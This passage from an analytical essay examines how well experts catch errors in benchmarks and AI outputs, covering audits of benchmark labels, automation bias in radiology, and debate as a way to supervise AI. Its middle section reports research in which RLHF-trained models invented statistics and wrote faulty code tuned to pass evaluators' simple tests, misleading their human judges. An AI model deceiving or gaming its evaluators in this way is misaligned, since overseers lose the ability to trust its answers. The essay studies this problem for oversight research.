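Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring claims central to the report's argument or flagged as doubtful by an automatic checker. The specialists then labelled each claim according to whether the published literature supported it, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

These claims included 143 known-answer items, 23 supported and 120 unsupported. Huang and colleagues had aimed for one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. They made each unsupported claim by taking a real sentence from a report and adding a type of error they had seen AI systems make in a pilot study. They then had to confirm only that the change made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than verifying a claim from scratch. For the supported claims, they chose narrow statements with an explicit citation, such as a single statistic. A language model checked each one against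 its source, and then a person did.

The planted errors were subtle. One swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil. Another changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300. A third described persistence as the primary factor associated with language learners' listening scores, when the study had found it was one of several.

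Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. About a month after the labelling ended, Huang and colleagues showed them the hidden claims and explained how the team had made each one. The specialists accepted 99.3% of the official answers, so a faulty answer key is unlikely to explain the low score.

### From labelling to auditing

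Next, the same specialists settled disputes between their own labels and those of an AI verifier, a program that searches for evidence and gives a verdict with written reasons. Huang and colleagues call this procedure Audit-then-Score. It has five steps:

1. The specialists' unaided labels form the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI verifier checks every claim. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its reasons and evidence.
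3. A specialist compares the two positions and changes the label only if the verifier has the stronger evidence or reasoning.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and only then do the researchers score the verifier against it.
5. A stronger verifier challenges the new version, and the process repeats.

The specialists did not know how good each verifier was. Huang and colleagues told them that both the verifier's labels and their own contained mistakes.

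| Round | What the specialists did | Claims needing work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labelled claims unaided | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audited a general-purpose agent using GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | Audited a purpose-built verifier using GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85–86% |
| 3 | Audited the same verifier using GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

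Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of individual verdicts that matches the first audit. Converted from percentages to counts, the verifier judged 104 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, and the specialists ended with 115 correct. The specialists did better than they had alone, and better than if they had accepted all of the verifier's verdicts.

The specialists initially mislabeled 56 claims. The verifier was right about 40 of them, and the specialists accepted its correction on 32. It was wrong about the other 16, and none of those labels improved. The procedure has trouble catching mistakes that the specialists and the verifier share, because it audits a claim only when the verifier disagrees with the current label. The specialists also replaced a correct label with the verifier's wrong one on four claims.

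Huang and colleagues also used the records to estimate what would have happened with fewer audits. If the specialists had settled a random quarter of the disputes in each round, accuracy would have reached 76.2% by the end. Settling three-quarters would have brought it to 89.5%, nearly as high as with all of them settled.

### What the two figures measure

The 60.8% is not an estimate of how often experts are right about ordinary claims, because about 84% of the hidden claims were unsupported. A person who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored about 84%, assuming that either of the two unsupported labels counted as correct, as when Huang and colleagues score their verifiers. The specialists had no reason to expect so many errors. Only 27% of the other claims in the main set turned out to be unsupported.

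If the specialists recognised all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. With that hit rate and no false alarms, they would be right about 87% of ordinary claims, mostly because 73% of those claims are sound. If they wrongly rejected some of the supported claims, they caught more of the errors but would do worse on ordinary claims. Both cases are compatible with the published score, and in both the specialists missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. They may have missed nearly half.

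The score also depends on how hard the items are. A specialist can know a lot about soil bacteria without knowing which of two papers reported a particular result, so catching the swapped citations mostly takes the patience to look them up. The low score may reflect a lack of patience as much as a lack of knowledge. But real reports contain the same types of error, and checking them takes the same patience.

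Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students because, in pilot work, faculty members and other senior researchers often paid less attention to fine detail despite their broad expertise. More senior experts might still have done better, but the small number of specialists is probably a bigger weakness. The main set contains 15 reports, and each specialist chose three, which suggests that only about five people took part. Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 15 reports to test whether a few unusual ones were driving the results. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher in the last round than in the previous one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9. The resampling treats reports checked by the same person as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty about how other specialists would perform.

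Huang and colleagues conclude from the rise to 90.9% that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers. But in the later rounds, the specialists looked at disputed claims again, had evidence that a verifier had already found, and chose between two written positions instead of starting from nothing. No comparison group rechecked the same claims without a verifier or discussed them with a second specialist, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each of auditing, extra time and better evidence.

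Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from combining two separate attempts. When Huang and colleagues had AI verifiers audit one another, with no human expert involved, the result was always more accurate than the audited verifier alone. A weaker verifier auditing a stronger one did about as well as a stronger one auditing a weaker one. They concluded that accuracy was limited mainly by the available evidence rather than by skill at judging it. If the same holds for people, an expert auditor's accuracy depends heavily on how well the verifier searches for evidence.

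The finished labels are less suitable for ranking verifiers used to revise them. With the same underlying model, Huang and colleagues' own verifier scored 83.4% on the benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best existing alternative. Specialists approved each change it proposed, but the labels may still be biased towards its way of finding evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that updates could tune a benchmark to the verifiers and auditors involved, and they plan to have experts recheck it periodically.

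### Errors in benchmarks that experts wrote or checked

Mathematicians wrote the very difficult problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and other mathematicians reviewed each one for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed again and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate, when Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

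Epoch AI eventually found errors in 42% of the problems, far more than the earlier figure of 5%. In June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. Some of the corrections may have been minor, and Epoch may have become stricter about what counts as an error. Even so, the gap suggests that a second expert review can miss most of the mistakes that the first one missed.

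Three reviewers per item can also miss errors. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software, using automatic tests to check each fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems in 2024, with three people judging each one independently, partly to remove problems whose tests would reject a correct solution. OpenAI kept 500.

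For the 2026 audit, OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including 49 where the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose a different name would fail.

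OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failure, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of them.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. Its tasks are drawn automatically from the histories of software projects, so most of their flaws are not mistakes by expert reviewers, but the audit is useful for comparing two ways of finding flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review of each flagged task by five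 engineers identified 249 as broken.

These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, and OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Much of the difference arose because the engineers more often reported tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Neither count includes any flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

Humanity's Last Exam had an additional problem because of how its organisers selected questions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), academics and other experts wrote the benchmark's 2,500 questions, and the organisers rejected any question that leading AI models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate-level training commented on the remaining questions, which organisers and experts then approved. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on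 each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

The share of errors in the finished exam can be much larger than the share of mistakes that experts make when writing questions, because the organisers' rule kept questions where models failed to match the official answer. A model can fail to match it because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong official answers that no model gives. If the models solve 80% of the other 900, the rule keeps all 100 faulty questions and only 180 sound ones. The error rate rises from 10% to 36% before any reviewer sees the questions.

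FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of those tools and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

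In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers, because some revisions could be small changes to wording or notation, and questions remained unresolved for several reasons, including disagreement between experts and a lack of reviewers with the right knowledge.

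Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revisions, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. Accurate corrections would produce gains like these. But Zhai and colleagues, who work at the AI developer Alibaba, used answers from several models to help find and repair faulty questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers biased any corrections towards the models' own mistakes, that would also have raised scores.

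Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts labelled sentences from AI answers. They sampled 200 sentences labelled definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and their AI verifier gave a different verdict on 90. They excluded 14 that were not factual claims and gave 30 of the remaining 76 to new experts who did not know either verdict. These experts agreed with the verifier on 28. In one case, the original expert had marked as correct the claim that an in-memory database does not store data on disk, although many do. The new experts checked only sentences on which the verdicts differed, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

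### How far experts agree when they grade AI work

Most audits also rely on expert judgement to decide what counts as an error. Many outputs have no answer key, so researchers can report only how often experts agree. The HealthBench physicians disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, and in GDPval the experts who compared professional work agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

Agreement also depends on which quality the experts are grading. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a system designed to answer pregnant women's questions in India. Three medical professionals with experience in maternal health graded 59 of its answers from 1 (best) to 3. All three graded 18 answers, two graded 25, and only one graded the remaining 16.

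Jha and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. They also compared each expert's score with the average of the others' scores.

| Quality graded | Weighted kappa | Range between pairs of experts | Within half a point of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 78% |
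| Fit with the local context | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.60 | 75% |
| Communication | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.19 | 72% |

The experts agreed more about whether an answer was medically correct than about whether it was well communicated. Jha and colleagues say this is because judgments of tone, clarity and how alarming an answer sounds are subjective. Judging by the last column, the difference in agreement seems smaller than the difference in kappa. When nearly all scores fall at the same end of a short scale, a few small differences can bring kappa close to zero. Each pair of experts also had only 18 to 39 answers in common for correctness and communication.

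The experts disagreed considerably even on correctness (kappa = 0.45), and the study had no answer key to show which expert was right. Two of the 59 answers received very poor correctness scores, and both were to questions that left out important details. In one, the chatbot reassured a woman based on a stage of pregnancy she had not mentioned.

### Why experts make these mistakes

Limited time is the simplest explanation. A reviewer who has a few minutes for a question in Humanity's Last Exam can check that it makes sense but usually can't work out the answer. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer with less time has to trust at least part of the author's solution. Huang and colleagues report just over 400 hours of expert work. Even if nearly all of that time went into the 621 claims in their main set, experts had only about 25 minutes per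 claim in the unaided round.

An expert's knowledge can also be narrower than the question. In pilot checks by Huang and colleagues, specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning were slower and less accurate on a report about systems that look up documents before answering. An outsider would see both subjects as the same branch of AI. Researchers who had changed topics also lost touch with recent papers in their old field. Adding a second expert didn't always help, because a reviewer from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first. Deferring increases agreement without making the labels more accurate.

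Long documents make checking harder still. Annotators in the same pilot concentrated well on the first few claims, but their work got worse as they moved through a report. Huang and colleagues responded by sampling claims instead of asking specialists to check every one, and by building software that let people stop and resume later. The pilot observations are informal, so they can't show how many of the specialists' mistakes came from fatigue rather than gaps in their knowledge.

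Vague criteria can also lead two experts to grade an output differently, even when they understand it equally well. At the start of the maternal-health project, neither the medical nor the technical experts knew which criteria to use, and they worked them out by discussing early versions of the chatbot. An early AI grader marked some advice as incorrect because the advice followed guidelines specific to India. A doctor trained in another country could do the same, and more time with the answer would not help unless someone had specified which guidelines to apply.

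## Does expertise protect an evaluator from a convincing wrong answer?

Experts often miss errors even when they check a claim on their own. Judging an AI system's answer can be harder because the answer often comes with a confident argument for it, and the developer may have trained the system to produce answers that earlier evaluators approved of.

### Why approval favours hidden errors

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a developer keeps the answers that a rater approves. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% are obviously wrong and 10% are subtly wrong. A lay rater approves 95% of the correct answers, 5% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. An expert differs only in approving 30% of the subtle errors.

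| Per 100 answers | Model produces | Lay rater approves | Expert approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Obviously wrong | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtly wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 66.5 | 61.5 |
| Share that is wrong | 40% | 14% | 7% |

The answers the expert approves are half as likely to be wrong as those the lay rater approves. But subtle errors, which are a quarter of the model's mistakes, make up 84% of the mistakes the lay rater approves and 67% of those the expert approves.

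Training on these approvals can also change the kinds of mistakes the model makes. With the lay rater, replacing an obvious error with a correct answer raises the chance of approval from 5% to 95%, and replacing it with a subtle error raises it to 80%. If the model can't find the correct answer, a subtle error still earns most of the reward that a correct answer would. With the expert, a subtle error raises the chance of approval only to 30%, so a correct answer earns much more reward than a subtle error.

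In the worst case, training turns every obvious error into a subtle one without making any more answers correct. The lay rater's approval rate still rises from 66.5% to 89%, which looks like a large improvement. The expert's approval rate rises less, from 61.5% to 69%, but the expert now approves 30% of the wrong answers, up from 11%. Expertise reduces the problem, but would eliminate it only if the expert caught subtle errors as reliably as obvious ones.

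### Readers and programmers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small language models that are now well out of date. They measured how well people judged each model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

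Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of answers to this kind of reading question. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

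The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct (the false-positive rate) and the share of all their judgements that were wrong.

| Task and training | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
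| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

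The trained reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

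The evaluators had relevant skills, but Wen and colleagues did not compare more skilled people with less skilled ones. The programmers accepted fewer wrong answers than the readers did, but they also had more time and could run the programs, so the difference may not be due to expertise.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of the effect may come from serious bugs in the training code rather than from ordinary RLHF. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), though the average story had about 5,000, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

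Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and reran the reading task with the general reward model, but they also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the long texts again, accuracy was lower but still didn't fall during training, so the newer model or the added reasoning probably explains part of the improvement. They did not rerun the other experiments or test any human evaluators. The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in such training, and that human raters who are short of time can't check a long source either.

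This dispute is about how a model comes to produce misleading answers. It doesn't change the finding that people with suitable skills accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers in the reading task and nearly half in the programming task.

### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

Radiology allows a more direct test of expertise, because researchers can give doctors with different amounts of experience the same images and the same wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

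| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly. Dratsch told RSNA, a radiology society, that his team had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also swayed the most experienced.

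Some of these mistakes might have happened without the AI. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same images without one, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. But this would not explain why inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

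The benefit of experience can be hard to see in overall accuracy. If the radiologists behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the very experienced group would be right about 80% of the time and the inexperienced group about 77%. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, the figures would be about 71% and 62%. A hospital with a very accurate AI might conclude that senior readers add little, although they would still catch many more of its mistakes than inexperienced readers would.

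A smaller study found that experience could protect readers completely, at least on average. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

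The study, with 30 readings per group, was too small to rule out a moderate effect on very experienced readers. Even without the AI, these readers saw something suspicious in 11 of 30 readings. The study also tested only the AI's false alarms. A reader who dismisses a harmless feature the AI marked might still overlook a real aneurysm the AI missed.

Training doctors in the use of AI does not seem to protect them from wrong advice either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez considers most evidence of this kind preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

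AI can still improve results overall. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez also describes, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Automation bias may have caused some mistakes in that trial, but the AI's help outweighed them. By contrast, physicians did not score significantly higher on written diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), although the model alone scored 92%. Doctors can evidently also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice.

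### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

In most of these experiments, the evaluator sees the AI's answer before reaching a verdict. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) reversed the order in *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system of the same name that grades teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first graded 12 videos alone on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

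Dong and colleagues replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, at least two points from the original on a five-point scale. They told participants that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. Participants disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with the accurate scores 10% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

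Participants missed more than half of the errors planted in the AI's scores but rarely adopted them. After seeing a planted error, they changed their own score in only 21% of the 312 ratings, and 17% of those changes, or about 11 ratings, were towards the planted score. Dong and colleagues interpret the low rate of revision as a gap between detecting a bad output and acting on it, but a participant who noticed an error in the AI's score usually had no reason to change their own.

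Scoring the videos before seeing the AI's scores may have protected the EduPanel participants, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment had made no earlier judgment of their own. However, no group in the EduPanel study saw the AI's scores first, and grading a video differs from diagnosing cancer in many other ways. People may also keep their first score because changing it takes effort. Participants revised only 17% of their ratings after seeing accurate AI scores, so they may have disregarded good advice as well as bad.

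The 44% is also a weak guide to the value of domain expertise, because the study had no lay comparison group and Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that people could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. Such knowledge matters, though. One video about meiosis, a form of cell division, contained an unplanted error that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. EduPanel detected the error, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation when they graded the video alone. They knew about teaching but were lay raters on this point, and one wrote that they didn't know enough to judge the explanation.

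### Suspicion and knowledge

People's attitudes to AI can also affect how many of its errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared beside a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

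Workers who were more favourable to AI accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This pattern held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they did not adjust for education.

The sceptics may have been more suspicious without being better at telling right figures from wrong ones. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, and four of the seven figures were wrong. A worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every figure 43%. Flagging more figures, even at random, would therefore have improved accuracy on average, which it would not do if most figures were right.

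Changes to the task had little effect on accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did showing three wrong figures at the start instead of three right ones. When Beck and colleagues required workers to supply the correct figure each time they rejected one, workers rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it.

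The knowledge workers needed made a much larger difference. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. On one table the AI's figure was correct, so suspicion would not have helped. Recognizing that it was correct required knowing about two methods of accounting for emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Specialists in emissions reporting would probably have done better on these items, but Beck and colleagues did not test any.

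### Explanations that make people less careful

An evaluator who lacks the relevant knowledge might ask an AI system to explain its answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 members of the public, who judged 15 AI-generated answers about articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had selected, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

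The group with AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were correct. They were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than the other two groups. Their overall accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.7% for the group with the full article and 83.1% for the group with selected passages, but these differences were not significant.

These averages can be used to estimate how each group treated right and wrong answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that a group accepted is

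(share of all answers accepted − overall accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the group with AI explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%, so they caught about 40%. The table shows the same calculation for all three groups.

| What participants saw | Average time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
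| Selected passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |

The last three columns are rough estimates, but the groups' d′ values are surprisingly close. The explanations seem mainly to have made people less suspicious, and to have only slightly affected their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who let through 60% of the errors would still be a poor safeguard.

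Irons and colleagues suggest that professionals who work with such data may be less inclined to accept AI explanations, but they tested only lay people. The articles were also written for the public. A lay reader might not be able to check an answer about a specialist text, even with the full source.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to mistaken AI output, found that general warnings meant to make people more suspicious have weak and mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, perhaps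 because it made the answers easier to check.

The AI explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues were also one-sided. The researchers prompted the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes pointed out the mistake instead. Participants who saw a persuasive case for a wrong answer usually had no one to point out what it left out. Debate is meant to fix this by having a second AI system argue against the first.

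## Can debate let judges without expertise oversee systems that know more?

### Testing help on questions that experts can answer

To test whether debate works, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but someone else can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for this called *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses an AI model that knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or consulting medical literature. The non-experts are in the position of someone overseeing a future system that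 knows more than anybody, except that an expert can find their mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and professional subjects. The other answered QuALITY questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Both groups answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 others without it.

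| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. But on the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, taking them from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

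Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which made the experiment easier than real oversight because it could teach them when to believe the model. The experiment was also very small, with five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did far better alone than the others (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Those two didn't need the model, so they were unsuitable for sandwiching, but without them we can't tell whether its advice would have made capable people less accurate.

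### How debate and consultancy work

The model in that experiment was at least trying to be helpful. Debate and consultancy test what happens when an adviser may be arguing for a wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates as follows:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and gives a starting probability for each.
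2. Two debaters, each assigned one of the answers, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge asks questions or comments and updates the probabilities. The debaters then reply in turn.
4. The judge either asks for another round or stops, and the latest probabilities become the verdict.

Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the source text. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so a debater could misinterpret the text but couldn't pass off an invented passage as a quote.

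Consultancy followed the same steps, but the single adviser had twice as much space. Michael and colleagues meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a system has learned to sound right to a person who can't check its claims.

The argument for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If a debater leaves out a paragraph that disproves its case, an opponent who has read the same text can win by pointing to that paragraph. If this assumption holds, training AI systems to win debates should also train them to avoid claims that an opponent could refute.

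Michael and colleagues ranked judges by a score that rewarded honest probabilities and short sessions:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives up immediately at 50% scores −1. Before the time penalty, a judge who is 95% sure scores −0.07 if right and −4.32 if wrong, so a confident mistake lowers the score far more than a confident correct verdict raises it.

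### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

The early experiments with human judges all used QuALITY stories, and they either had no AI debaters or used models that are now far out of date. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. The judges, 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with the story. Seeing quotes picked out by the writers raised the judges' accuracy, but adding the writers' arguments did not raise it further. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the story and quotes, and 68% to 72% with the story, quotes and arguments.

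*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals, because the writers in the earlier study could not answer each other. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotes, and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, which was not a significant difference. When the judges had a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, they were wrong about 13% to 14% of the time with or without arguments.

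In both experiments, the judges could search the story themselves, but reading arguments left them less time to do so. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions, but the judges were always people. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer in the 413 sessions.

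| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy only when people did the arguing. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the mistaken verdicts in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. An opponent is less useful when the consultant's lies are easy to spot, so the lack of a significant difference with GPT-4 is weak evidence about the much more persuasive models available now.

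Human debate was also the only condition in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for declaring a 50% chance at the start. In the other three conditions, judges averaged less than that even though they were right at least 74% of the time. Overconfidence can explain most of these low scores. A judge who always claims to be 95% sure and is right 74% of the time averages about −1.18, even without the time penalty.

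The ten-point advantage of human debate calls for some caution because Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over that time. The judges also had much more practice at following arguments than most raters would have.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same type of question and found that debate helped AI judges more than consultancy did. Judges became more accurate when debaters were selected for persuasiveness but less accurate when consultants were, because consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. This supports the idea that an opponent becomes more valuable as advisers become more convincing. But results with AI judges vary by task. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no hidden text to draw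 on, debate did not consistently beat asking the AI judge for an answer directly.

### More recent trials with human judges

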